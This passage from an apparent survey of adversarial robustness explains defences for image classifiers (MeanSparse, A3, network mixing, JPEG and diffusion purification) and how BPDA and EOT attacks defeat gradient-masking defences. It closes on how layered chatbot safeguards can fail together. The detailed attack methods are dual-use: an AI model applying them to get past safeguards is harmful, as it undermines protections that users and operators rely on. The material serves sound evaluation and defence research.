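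The stem is the first part of the network to process the image. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares and turns each one into features in a single step. A convolutional stem slides small, overlapping filters across the image and reduces the resolution gradually. It may be preferable because tiny changes to many inputs add up in a weighted sum, as they do in vulnerable linear models, and each of its filters sums fewer inputs. A 16-by-16 colour patch contains 768 values, while a 3-by-3 filter covers 27. With weights of the same average size, an L∞ attacker can change the patch's weighted sum about 28 times as much. The convolutional stem still combines all the pixels, but over several layers, and adversarial training can train those layers to dampen the change.

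In 2023 Peng and colleagues combined several of these ideas in RaWideResNet, a redesign of WideResNet with a different distribution of width and depth, smooth activations, and units that rescale each channel by a learned factor. Amini and colleagues report that the 70-16 version has a robust accuracy of 71.07% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.69% for the best plain WideResNet-70-16 of the same year. Different teams trained the two networks, so the 0.38-point gap could easily come from differences in training.

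Wu and colleagues have since trained vision transformers that have no convolutional stem and do better than either. Such a stem is therefore not essential for high robustness, at least on images as small as CIFAR-10's.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse changes the values that enter each activation function. Amini and colleagues add it to a network after adversarial training, without changing any of the trained parameters. They run the training images through the network once and record each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ. From then on, every value z in that channel passes through this rule:

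output = μ if |z − μ| ≤ ασ, otherwise z

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.25. Every value between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes 0.5, while a value of 0.8 stays the same. The idea is that small deviations from the mean carry little information about the class of an ordinary image, but an attacker can exploit them.

On the ResNet-18 with GELU, α = 0.2 raised accuracy under attack from 49.12% to 50.37% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.59% to 84.32%. Too large an α also removes useful information. On an ImageNet network, α = 0.5 lowered clean accuracy from 73.58% to 61.78% and accuracy under attack by nine points. MeanSparse cannot replace adversarial training. On a ResNet-18 with standard training, accuracy under attacks with an L∞ bound of 8/255 stayed at practically zero.

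MeanSparse takes under two minutes to set up on CIFAR-10 and adds about 2% to the time an attack takes. Its benefit is hard to measure because a small change in z within the flat region around the mean leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD gets no direction from that unit. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this gradient masking and offer two checks. With α = 0.2, MeanSparse raised accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also wrote an adaptive version of 50-step PGD that penalises changes to the flattened values, which steers the attack towards values that MeanSparse lets through. The plain network had an accuracy of 51.56% under 50-step PGD. With MeanSparse, accuracy was 53.89% under ordinary PGD and 53.56% under the adaptive version, so most of the gain remained.

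Neither check is strong enough. Square Attack is much weaker than PGD even against the plain network. The adaptive attack still gets zero gradients in the flat regions, and its penalty makes it less likely to move a value out of one, even when the value is close to the edge. A common remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real operation forwards but replaces its gradient with that of a simpler function, often the identity function.

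MeanSparse's leaderboard gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 disappeared under the adapted attack, which justifies the concern. On that evidence, MeanSparse is not worth adding to a strong network, and its gains on ResNet-18 need the same kind of test before anyone relies on them.

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) does test a later design against BPDA. Its network uses soft thresholding, which moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount and sets values smaller than that amount to exactly zero. The network's robustness stayed about the same when the attack ignored the thresholding in computing gradients. The study also compared the network's computed gradients with estimates from tiny changes to the input, and they agreed. This check is weaker because it could miss masking of the kind in MeanSparse. The gradient in a flat region really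 is zero, so both methods would give the same result.

### Feature denoising and the A3 module

A change to an image that is too small to see can produce obvious noise in a network's features. In 2019 Xie and colleagues proposed a denoising block to remove this noise. The block replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over other positions, giving more weight to positions with similar features. A small convolution then mixes the channels, and the block adds the result back to the original features. Averaging cancels noise that varies from place to place, and the addition preserves detail that averaging would blur. The network learns to use the block during adversarial training.

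Later modules treat features more selectively. CAS and CIFS suppress channels that seem to carry the attack, FSR tries to repair such features instead of discarding them, and FPCM adjusts the balance of fine and coarse detail. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, compared these and other modules with their own, A3, using PGD-based adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same network without a module:

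| Module | ResNet-18, 20-step PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS (2021) | +0.90 | −0.88 | −1.56 |
| CIFS (2021) | +2.18 | −0.63 | −1.59 |
| FSR (2023) | +2.33 | +1.64 | +0.62 |
| FPCM (2023) | +0.80 | +1.86 | −0.82 |
| EMFF (2025) | +1.92 | +1.56 | +0.92 |
| FTA2C (2026) | +2.91 | +1.14 | −0.08 |
| A3 (2026) | +9.54 | +3.00 | +3.44 |

Every module seems to help against PGD, but CAS and CIFS reduce accuracy under AutoAttack. FPCM helps the smaller network but harms the larger one. A3's developers made the comparison, using the official code and recommended settings for the other modules. The figures for A3 need the most scrutiny because the developers were testing their own module.

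A3 processes the output of one of the network's last blocks in three steps:

1. It averages each channel over the image and passes the averages through a small learned layer, which marks some of the channels.
2. It adds up the absolute values of all activations (s₁) and of those in the marked channels (s₂), and computes f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).
3. It multiplies the marked channels by 1 − f and the others by f.

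If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 500, f is 0.90. The marked channels then shrink to 10% of their size and the others to 90%.

During training, A3 also computes an amplified version, which enlarges the channels instead of shrinking them. One extra loss applies when the shrunken version of an attacked image has a higher classification loss than the amplified version. A second loss pulls the network's scores for the shrunken version of the attacked image towards those for the clean image and away from those for the amplified version. After training, the network uses only the shrunken version.

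Gonçalves and colleagues report two overall measures of accuracy under attack. Their "ensemble" figure counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly without an attack and under FGSM, 20-step PGD, 100-step PGD and a Carlini-Wagner attack. They run AutoAttack separately. The CIFAR-10 results without and with A3 are below, where "standard" means PGD-based adversarial training and MART is a variant that puts more emphasis on misclassified images:

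| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Ensemble | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 85.04% → 84.37% | 46.05% → 51.04% | 44.28% → 47.28% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 84.02% → 83.77% | 48.26% → 50.97% | 46.98% → 49.27% |
| ResNet-18, MART | 81.92% → 82.69% | 47.56% → 50.86% | 45.88% → 47.29% |
| WideResNet-34-10, standard | 87.57% → 86.64% | 49.27% → 53.82% | 48.18% → 51.62% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 86.39% → 85.46% | 50.25% → 53.28% | 49.33% → 51.41% |
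| WideResNet-34-10, MART | 86.79% → 86.65% | 49.62% → 53.32% | 48.51% → 50.59% |

In all six rows, the gain is smaller under AutoAttack (1.4 to 3.4 points) than for the ensemble (2.7 to 5.0 points). AutoAttack is the stronger test, so its figures are the better measure of the gain. Clean accuracy falls by up to 0.93 points on CIFAR-10 and rises in one case. The trade-off can be worse on CIFAR-100. With TRADES, the WideResNet lost 2.10 points of clean accuracy there and gained only 0.95 under AutoAttack.

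Gonçalves and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with A3, then switched the module off so that activations passed through unchanged. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.72%, so 2.44 of the 3.00 points gained remained. But accuracy under 20-step PGD dropped from 58.66% to 51.56%. The active module therefore adds about seven points against PGD but only about half a point against AutoAttack. This suggests that the module mostly obstructs PGD, and that the genuine improvement comes mainly from the extra training losses.

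If this result holds on other networks, the best way to use A3 may be to train with it and then remove it. With the module off, the ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 85.11%, slightly above the 85.04% of the network trained without A3. Anyone who keeps the module should test its position. Moving it one block earlier in the WideResNet gave 87.34% clean accuracy and 51.69% under AutoAttack, both better than the default, but placing it after the first block reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 42.55%, well below the plain network's. All these robustness figures come from standard attacks, whereas an adaptive attack would also try to change which channels A3 marks.

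### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Instead of making one network both accurate and robust, a designer can combine two. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, run an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on the same image and average their class probabilities:

mixed probability of class i = (1 − a) · gᵢ + a · hᵢ

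Here gᵢ and hᵢ are the probabilities that the accurate and robust networks assign to class i, and a is the weight on the robust network.

An attacker can easily fool the accurate network, so the mixture needs to give the right answer even when that network fails completely. Let y be the robust network's answer and i any other class. The mixture ranks y at least as high as i when

(1 − a)(g_y − gᵢ) + a(h_y − hᵢ) ≥ 0

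In the worst case, the attacker makes the accurate network give class i a probability of 1 and class y a probability of 0. The first term is then −(1 − a), the lowest value it can take. The condition becomes a(h_y − hᵢ) ≥ 1 − a, or

h_y − hᵢ ≥ (1 − a)/a

The robust network's margin is the difference between the probabilities it gives its first and second choices. If the margin is at least (1 − a)/a for every change within the attack bound, where a is the robust network's weight in the mixture, the mixture gives the same answer as the robust network, whatever the accurate network outputs. When a is below 0.5, the required margin exceeds 1, which is impossible because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

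For a = 0.6, the required margin is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If, under attack, the robust network assigns probability 0.80 to the correct class and 0.10 to a wrong class, its margin is 0.70. Even if the accurate network assigns probability 1 to that same wrong class, the mixture gives the correct class 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 and the wrong class 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 = 0.46, so the answer stays correct. If the robust network's probabilities are instead 0.75 and 0.15, the margin is 0.60. The mixture then gives 0.45 to the correct class and 0.49 to the wrong one, and the attack succeeds.

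The accurate network helps on ordinary images that the robust network gets wrong by a small margin. If the robust network assigns a probability of 0.55 to a wrong class and 0.30 to the correct one, and the accurate network assigns them 0.01 and 0.98, the mixture assigns them 0.33 and 0.57.

The method therefore works if the robust network has large margins when it is right under attack and small ones when it is wrong on clean images. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 83.53% accuracy on clean images and 40.75% under AutoAttack. Its median margin was 0.933 when it was right under attack and 0.378 when it was wrong on clean images. With a = 0.6, most of its correct answers under attack would stay correct even if the accurate network failed completely. These margins are estimates, since AutoAttack searches for misclassifications and does not minimize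 the margin on images where it finds none.

With the mixing weight *a* just above 0.5, the mixture kept about two-thirds of this network's accuracy under PGD. Changing *a* adjusts the balance between clean accuracy and robustness without retraining, whereas changing the TRADES weight β requires training a new network. In tests with 20-step PGD, mixtures of an undefended network and a TRADES network gave better trade-offs between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack than networks trained with intermediate values of β.

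Bai and colleagues then let the weight vary with the input. In this version, called adaptive smoothing, a third network uses internal features of the other two to set the weight for each image. Ideally, it gives more weight to the accurate network on clean images and to the robust one on attacked images.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) returns to a fixed weight and removes the third network. It converts the accurate network's output into a probability of 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest. It also uses three adjustable numbers to transform the robust network's scores so that large margins grow and small ones shrink. A search over 512 combinations sets these numbers and the weight a. The chosen combination leaves the fewest mistakes on clean images with margins above (1 − a)/a, while keeping a set share of the correct answers under attack above that threshold. Measuring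 the margins requires first attacking about 1,000 images, and the search then takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

The results on CIFAR-100 are:

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack or stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network used in MixedNUTS | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |

MixedNUTS gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy over its robust network and loses 0.87 points under attack. Adaptive smoothing has ten points more clean accuracy than that network and about four points less accuracy under attack. Both trade-offs are much better than those from most changes inside a single network, but each system has to run at least two networks on every image.

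The attacks on adaptive smoothing were adaptive in important respects. They used gradients through the whole system, including the third network, and one version of AutoAttack was also designed to lower a. But the third network was trained on PGD-type attacks like those inside AutoAttack, and Bai and colleagues claim robustness only against the kinds of attack used in that training, so a new kind might do better. One safeguard is a minimum value for a. If a can never fall below 0.6, every answer with a robust margin of at least 0.67 remains safe even if the attacker controls a.

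MixedNUTS creates a different problem for attackers, because a probability that is always 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. Bai and colleagues designed their attacks to get around this and used a version of AutoAttack that records the smallest margin it finds. Each system's developers designed the attacks used to test it. An independent tester should pick one wrong class at a time, make the accurate network predict it, and use the rest of the allowed change to bring the robust network's margin over that class below (1 − a)/a.

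### Testing an architectural claim

Some recent papers claim gains of far more than a few percentage points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) replaces ordinary units with coupled oscillators, each a point that moves around a circle and tends towards a pattern consistent with its neighbours. The network is trained first to predict one view of an image from another and then to classify, without any adversarial examples. The paper reports 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, at the usual bound of 8/255. Without the first training stage, the oscillator network reached 64.98%, while an ordinary ResNet with that stage had almost no robustness.

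That figure is higher than the 73.71% of Bartoldson's network, but Habibi and colleagues warn that it is not directly comparable with the leaderboard because their oscillators start from random positions. Robustness drops sharply when each oscillator has four dimensions instead of two, even though clean accuracy rises. This sensitivity might mean that one setting makes gradients hard to follow. Defensive distillation also looked very strong until Carlini and Wagner wrote new attacks, so the robustness claim needs independent testing. Similar caution applies to networks that combine predictions at several resolutions or adapt to each input.

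A fair test of any architectural change compares it with a plain network under the same conditions:

1. **Same data.** Both networks learn from the same real and synthetic images. Extra images alone have raised robust accuracy by more than most structural changes do.
2. **Same training.** Both use the same loss, optimiser and number of training steps, with equal effort spent on tuning. If the change comes with new losses, as A3 does, a further run should keep the losses and switch off the structure.
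3. **Same compute.** If the change makes the network larger or slower, the plain network should get an equivalent increase in size or training. FTA2C nearly doubles the parameters of ResNet-18, from 11.17 million to 21.88 million, and a mixture should face a single network that costs as much to run as its parts together.

Researchers should then train each version several times and test it with an attack adapted to it. Amini's comparison of activation functions nearly meets the three conditions, but its 1.35-point gain for GELU still needs to be checked over repeated training runs.

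## Cleaning or randomising the input

Input preprocessing works with an existing classifier without retraining, but it takes time on every input and can remove details the classifier needs. Simple transformations give almost no protection against an attacker who plans for them. Purification with diffusion models protects better, though in later tests it was about a third less robust than originally claimed.

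### Rounding and smoothing

Colour-depth reduction rounds each colour value to the nearest of a set of fewer than the usual 256 levels. With eight levels, about 36 steps apart, every value from 92 to 127 becomes 109. An attacker who shifts a value from 120 to 125 therefore doesn't change the rounded value, but a shift to 128, still within the usual bound of 8 steps, changes it to 146.

Rounding colour values to levels 36 steps apart removes most small changes and magnifies the rest. If the values are spread evenly from 0 to 255, shifting each by 8 steps in a chosen direction carries about 22% of them over a rounding threshold, and each of these then moves by 36 steps. The average movement is still 8 steps, so a weighted sum over thousands of values can change as much as before if the attacker knows which values to shift. Rounding also turns gradual shading in clean images into visible bands,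 but it adds negligible computation.

Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. If an attack raises one pixel by 8 steps and lowers the next by 8, the two changes largely cancel, but a change that raises a whole patch survives. Clean images lose sharp edges and fine texture. Smoothing takes little computation because it only applies one small filter.

Cleaning and randomising the input both look much better against ready-made adversarial examples than against an attacker who knows they are in use. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, took ImageNet pictures that AutoAttack had altered and converted them back to ordinary 8-bit images. That alone raised accuracy to 38.25%, and a smoothing filter raised it to 55.85%. Conversion to 8 bits is not a defence, because an attacker can restrict the search to whole-number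 colour values from the start.

### Gradient masking and BPDA

Rounding also disrupts standard attacks by masking the gradient. The earlier two-feature classifier computes s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and outputs "positive" when s is above zero. Suppose a defence first rounds each feature to the nearest multiple of 0.25. The input (0.6, 0.3) becomes (0.5, 0.25), which scores 0.25 and is classified as "positive". Changing either feature by 0.01 leaves the rounded input the same, so the gradient with respect to the original input is zero. FGSM therefore has no direction to follow and leaves the input unchanged.

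Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced BPDA to get past such steps. With ε = 0.1, it works like this:

1. Run the real system forwards, which rounds (0.6, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.25).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the rounded point, about (−0.88, +1.31).
3. Treat the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1, and apply this gradient to the original input. The signs are (−1, +1), so the input moves to (0.5, 0.4).
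4. Run the real system again. It rounds the new input to (0.5, 0.5), which scores −0.5, and the answer is now "negative".

The approximation works because a rounded value stays close to the original. A real attack repeats these steps many times, which averages out errors in the approximate gradient. The forward pass has to use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation for both the forward and backward passes, their attacks became far weaker or failed completely.

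Rounding still protects some inputs once the attacker can find a direction. With ε = 0.07, the undefended classifier fails on (0.6, 0.3), but the rounded one does not, because x₂ can only reach 0.37 and the threshold is 0.375. Rounding makes the input (0.6, 0.37) more vulnerable, since a change of 0.01 moves x₂ over the threshold and flips the rounded classifier's answer, while the undefended classifier still answers correctly.

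Long computations can mask gradients too. If a defence passes an image through a network many times, the gradient may shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use. Easily checked symptoms of masking include an attack without gradient access beating one with full access, and accuracy staying above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.

### Random resizing and expectation over transformation

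A 2018 defence by Xie and colleagues enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame and fills the border with zeros. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. An attack that depends on exact pixel alignment may fail when the image moves. Clean images lose a little fine detail in resizing, and the classifier processes about 23% more pixels.

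PGD has trouble because each gradient is correct for only one random combination. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws:

gradient of the average loss ≈ (1/k) · sum over k draws of ∇ₓ loss(f(t(x)))

Here t is a random transformation and k is the number of draws. For one colour value, five draws might give gradients of +0.9, −0.4, +0.7, −0.3 and +0.6. An attacker who used only the second draw would lower the value, but the average gradient is +0.3, so raising it works better across the random transformations. If the transformation also rounds values, the attacker uses BPDA to estimate the gradient for each draw, then averages the estimates.

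Xie and colleagues tested their defence against an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Under the smaller attack, the classifier still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues applied EOT at an L∞ bound of 0.031 (about 8/255) and reduced this figure to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier failed in all ten runs.

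Randomness also gives an attacker repeated chances. In the rounding example, suppose the defence adds a random offset between −0.125 and 0.125 to each feature before rounding. The clean input (0.6, 0.3) is then misclassified in 20% of runs, and the attacked input (0.5, 0.4) in 60%. An attacker who can submit the attacked input three times has a 94% chance of at least one wrong answer. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, can come with a proof of robustness, but random resizing has no such proof.

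### What the 2018 tests found

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Five of the seven change the input before classification: a purifier called Defense-GAN and the four defences in this table.

| Defence | Test images | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
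|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The five transformations from Guo and colleagues were cropping and rescaling, colour-depth reduction, JPEG compression, and two methods with random steps. One drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and the other rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images. EOT alone defeated cropping and rescaling, and BPDA with the identity function defeated colour-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Defeating the two random methods took both EOT and BPDA.

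Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. It is a form of rounding and fails in the same way. PixelDefend, an early purifier, uses a generative model to search for the most probable image within a small distance of the input. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack through the whole system because the gradients vanish over so many steps, but BPDA avoids calculating them. Defense-GAN, which uses a different generative model, resisted BPDA better on handwritten digits, where the attack succeeded on only 45% of images.

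### JPEG and learned compression

JPEG splits an image into small blocks, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, usually more roughly for the fine ones. This removes many faint, fine-grained changes, along with some real texture, and can leave visible block edges. A learned codec compresses images with neural networks, using an encoder to turn the image into a compact code and a decoder to rebuild it. Some learned codecs are trained only to keep the result close to the original. Others are also trained to make it look realistic, so the decoder fills in plausible leaves or fur where the encoder discarded the detail.

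Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, put several codecs in front of an undefended ResNet-50 and attacked them at 4/255 on ImageNet. They used PGD with gradients through the codec, BPDA with the identity function, and BPDA with a separate network trained to imitate the codec. All the attacks in this table took ten steps:

| Codec | Trained for realism | Clean accuracy | PGD through the codec | Strongest attack |
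|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | no | 70.30% | 8.72% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior | no | 78.73% | 78.84% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | yes | 61.53% | 11.83% | 11.83% |
| ELIC | no | 60.03% | 16.43% | 16.43% |
| CRDR, low setting | partly | 46.02% | 16.30% | 16.30% |
| CRDR, high setting | yes | 61.72% | 35.88% | 34.50% |
| MRIC, low setting | partly | 52.80% | 26.68% | 26.68% |
| MRIC, high setting | yes | 63.06% | 39.00% | 39.00% |

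Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. PGD had no effect on it, even with 400 steps and a bound of 16/255, and replacing the gradient with random numbers gave almost the same result. Adversarial examples made for the classifier alone cut accuracy to 48.76%, and those made using the imitation network cut it to under 1%.

Realistic output seems harder to attack. Turning up the realism setting in CRDR and MRIC raised accuracy both on clean images and under attack. Räber and colleagues suggest that the invented detail covers what remains of the attack and keeps the picture similar to the classifier's training images. Realism is not the only factor, though, since HiFiC did worse than ELIC.

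The ten-step figures are much too high. On 5,000 images, CRDR's high setting fell from 36.10% after ten steps to 19.22% after 400, and its low setting fell from 16.24% to 7.68%. Realism still helps, but its advantage shrinks from 20 points to under 12. At 8/255, the high setting reached only 6.46% after 400 steps. Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the advantage, because the loss around attacked images is about equally uneven at both settings. But it varies about six times as much as for the classifier alone, so both settings may mask gradients to some extent, and a better attack could lower both figures.

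Even the realistic codecs are a poor replacement for adversarial training. CRDR takes 1.5 seconds to process 100 images that the classifier handles in 0.5 seconds, so the whole system takes four times as long as the classifier alone. In the same study, an adversarially trained network from 2019 adds no running time and has an accuracy of 62.42% on clean images, about the same as CRDR's, and 33.20% under PGD at 4/255.

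### Purification with diffusion models

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a diffusion model as a preprocessor called DiffPure:

1. Add a fixed amount of random noise to the input.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps, with a little fresh randomness at each step.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

On CIFAR-10, the first step reduces the image's contrast by about 5% and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0-to-255 scale. That is five times the attacker's change of 8, but random noise mostly cancels out in a weighted sum. For a linear classifier reading all 3,072 values with weights of equal size, the attack would still have about ten times the effect of the noise. The denoiser therefore has to provide much of the defence, by moving the noisy image towards images like those it was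 trained on.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike, but not that a particular attacked image returns to its original class. Too much noise destroys the object in the image, so the amount is a compromise. On CIFAR-10, raising the noise setting from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02%, compared with 94.78% for RobustBench's undefended network of the same architecture.

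A purified picture also differs visibly from the original. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) reports that DiffPure's output on ImageNet has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.5 decibels, which corresponds to an error of about 13.5 steps per colour value. An attacker on ImageNet may usually change each value by at most 4 steps. Unusual colours are a particular problem because classifiers often train on pictures with randomly altered colours and diffusion models usually do not. The purifier may therefore make an oddly coloured but recognisable object look more like something familiar.

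Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about five points higher than the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data at the time. DiffPure also seemed to work against attacks that adversarial training had not prepared for. A ResNet-50 trained on L∞ attacks had 19.2% accuracy under an L2 attack and 4.8% under one that slightly warps the image, while DiffPure had 70.9% and 55.0%.

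### How later attacks lowered DiffPure's figures

Nie and colleagues tested their defence with adaptive attacks, using EOT over 20 draws, but the gradient was the weak point of these attacks. Ordinary backpropagation through dozens of denoising steps needs more memory than a graphics processor has, so they used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation. This method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

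Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead attacked a shortened version of the process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. Its gradients fit in memory and still work against the full defence. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier, computed the full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. The published tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 compare as follows:

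| Test | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA with EOT | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack with EOT, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, shortened process | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, shortened process | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | PGD with EOT, full gradients | 41.21% or 45.83%, depending on the sampler |

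All of these attacks account for the purifier, but their results still range from 41% to 81%. BPDA is the weakest because it assumes that the purifier barely changes the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) confirms that this assumption roughly holds for smoothing filters and JPEG but not for diffusion models, which substantially alter even clean images. AutoAttack also overstated DiffPure's robustness by about 17 points compared with PGD and EOT.

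Under an L2 bound of 0.5, DiffPure kept 79.45% accuracy in Lee and Kim's strongest test, so not every robustness claim failed. But at the usual L∞ bound, its accuracy was 41% to 47%, below the 50.09% of the small PreActResNet-18 trained without extra data. DiffPure's advantage over that network is in clean accuracy, which is higher by about eight points or more.

Much of DiffPure's resistance seems to come from its randomness. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising deterministic, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives the attacker the exact random numbers the defence will use, and concludes that these purifiers mostly evade the attack's direction and do little to remove the perturbation. This test helps diagnose how the defence works, but it isn't a fair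 measure of robust accuracy, because a real attacker wouldn't know those numbers if the system drew fresh ones for every image. Still, the result suggests that attacks that average better over the randomness, or make repeated attempts, could lower the published figures further.

Attacks outside the norm bounds do more damage. DiffBreak, introduced by Kassis and colleagues in 2025, can spread smooth, low-frequency changes across the image and limit them by how different the image looks. A denoiser trained to remove fine-grained noise tends not to remove such changes. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 46.84%, because the attacker had different limits, but it undermines the claim that diffusion purification works against any kind of attack. *TARO*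 also reports that its own purifier resists DiffBreak much better, but no independent group seems to have checked this result.

### Newer purifiers and their running costs

Lee and Kim also proposed a stronger defence, which purifies the image several times with gradually increasing noise. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 42.15% under PGD at 4/255, but they tested it with the attack that had broken DiffPure and did not design a new one. In a small test at 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced its accuracy to about 20%.

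In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) use more noise both when diffusing the image and when restoring it. Their method steers the result into a ring around the input, far enough away to escape the attack but close enough to keep the right class. They report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255 and call it a record for both purification and adversarial training. Kai Wang measured 58.3% for an adversarially trained transformer, which contradicts the claim about adversarial training. The claim about purification depends on AutoAttack, which was not the strongest test of earlier purifiers.

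Speed is the clearer improvement. Nguyen and colleagues measured the time to purify one ImageNet picture on an H100, a fast data-centre processor:

| Purifier | Denoising steps | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim's defence | 620 | 46.98 |
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 |

Even a second per image is too slow for video or a busy web service. Far fewer steps may be enough. In *ADBM*'s tests, cutting one sampler from 100 steps to one left robust accuracy at about 41% and lowered clean accuracy only from 93.50% to 91.80%. Fewer steps also make the defence easier to test, because computing full gradients then takes little memory.

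*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adds strong noise only where the classifier's activations are high and weak noise elsewhere, to preserve more of the clean image. The diffusion model first repairs the heavily disturbed regions and then cleans the whole picture. The paper tests the method with 200-step PGD, EOT and a shortened process, as Lee and Kim recommend. But the method derives its map of important regions from the attacked image, and the cutoff between strong and weak noise has no useful gradient. A full adaptive attack would also try to change the map so that the strong noise falls in the wrong places.

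A purifier can also learn directly to turn attacked images back into clean ones, without diffusion. Chen and Lu's version changes ImageNet pictures by about 4.6 steps per colour value, a third of DiffPure's error, and handles unusual colours better. But their robustness tests use attacks that do not account for the purifier. DISCO, an earlier purifier trained in the same way, had 47.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA and 0% when Lee and Kim attacked it using its real gradients.

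## When a second layer adds protection

Stacking defences should help when the layers fail on different inputs, because one layer can then stop what another lets through. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, argues that its layers will rarely fail together because they examine different things, such as word patterns, meaning and the course of a conversation. But it concedes that an attack that gets past one of the layers that rely on meaning may get past the others too. Designers therefore need to measure how often layers fail on the same input, even when the layers look different.

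### The co-failure formula

Suppose an attack breaches one layer on a share p₁ of inputs and another layer on a share p₂. It breaches both on a share

p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where r is the correlation between the two layers' failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that this formula is exact for any two layers tested on the same inputs. The first term is the share that would breach both if the failures were independent, and the second term corrects for their tendency to coincide.

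If each layer fails on 30% of attacked inputs (p₁ = p₂ = 0.3), independent layers fail together on 9%. If their failures are correlated with r = 0.6, the correlation adds 0.6 × 0.21, or 12.6 percentage points, for a total of 21.6%. Out of 1,000 attacked inputs, the first layer lets 300 through. An independent second layer would stop 210 of these, but the correlated one stops only 84.

The largest possible r depends on how often each layer fails. If one layer fails on 30% of inputs and the other on 10%, they can't both fail on more than 10%, which limits r to about 0.51. The share of inputs that breach both layers is therefore easier to compare across pairs of layers than r. Approximations of this share can also mislead. *CivicShield* blends the independent estimate with the failure rate of the worst layer. In the example above, setting its correlation parameter to 0.6 gives 18.5% instead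 of 21.6%.

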